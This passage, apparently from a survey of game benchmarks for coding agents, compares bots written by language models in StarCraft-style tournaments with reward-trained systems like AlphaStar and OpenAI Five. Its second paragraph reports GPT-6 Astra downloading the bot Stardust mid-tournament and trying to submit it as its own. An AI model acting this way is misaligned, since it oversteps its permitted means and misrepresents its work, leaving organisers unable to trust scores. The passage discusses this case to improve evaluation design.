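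Running Gauntlet's unlimited sessions against Stardust would show how much of the gap is due to time. Using the same game on both sides would also help, because Brood War and StarCraft II differ in units, unit behaviour and interfaces, and programs for one cannot play the other.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026), which quotes Kotaku, reports that GPT-6 Astra downloaded the bot Stardust during a StarSkirmish tournament in early October and tried to use it in place of its own. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code. Any wins with the downloaded bot would have measured Stardust's strength, so a score is meaningful only if the organisers control what an agent can download and check where its code came from. Version 0.2 gives the agents no internet access.

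### What a written bot still tests

When a coding agent writes the program that plays the game, the learning happens in its edits to that program. The agent still has to find out what works from practice games. Huang and Xiao found that in the unpublished dungeon game, agents that could play while writing scored 10 to 78 percentage points higher than agents that could not, depending on the model.

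Coding agents also need far less play than the systems that learned from rewards. OpenAI Five needed the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, while a StarSkirmish agent has an hour. The comparison is uneven because a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, which may include guides to the game and the code of earlier bots. Chollet's objection to judging a system by its skill at one game applies here too, since that skill may come from prior knowledge instead of unlimited practice.

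These tests also leave out most of what made the games interesting for multi-agent learning. A single program gives all the orders, as AlphaStar's network did, so it has no teammates to coordinate with. The built-in AI and the StarSkirmish roster also do not adapt to the program an agent is writing, whereas AlphaStar trained against opponents that adapted to it.

Fog of war remains, but how much a bot written by a language model needs to scout depends on the opponent. If the bot can beat a predictable script with one strong attack, it gains little from scouting. The finished program cannot develop new responses during evaluation, and neither test lets people play it repeatedly to search for a weakness, as they did with the Capture the Flag agents and OpenAI Five.

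LLM Skirmish (2026) restores an adaptive opponent by having two language models write programs for a one-against-one strategy game and letting each change its strategy between the five rounds of a tournament. To test teamwork, a separate agent would have to write the program for each player on a team, and each program would have to receive only that player's view. The agents would then have to agree on roles beforehand or write programs that could work them out during play. In Brood War Bench, subagents controlled the same army without a shared plan, which suggests that this would be difficult even for models that write good programs alone.
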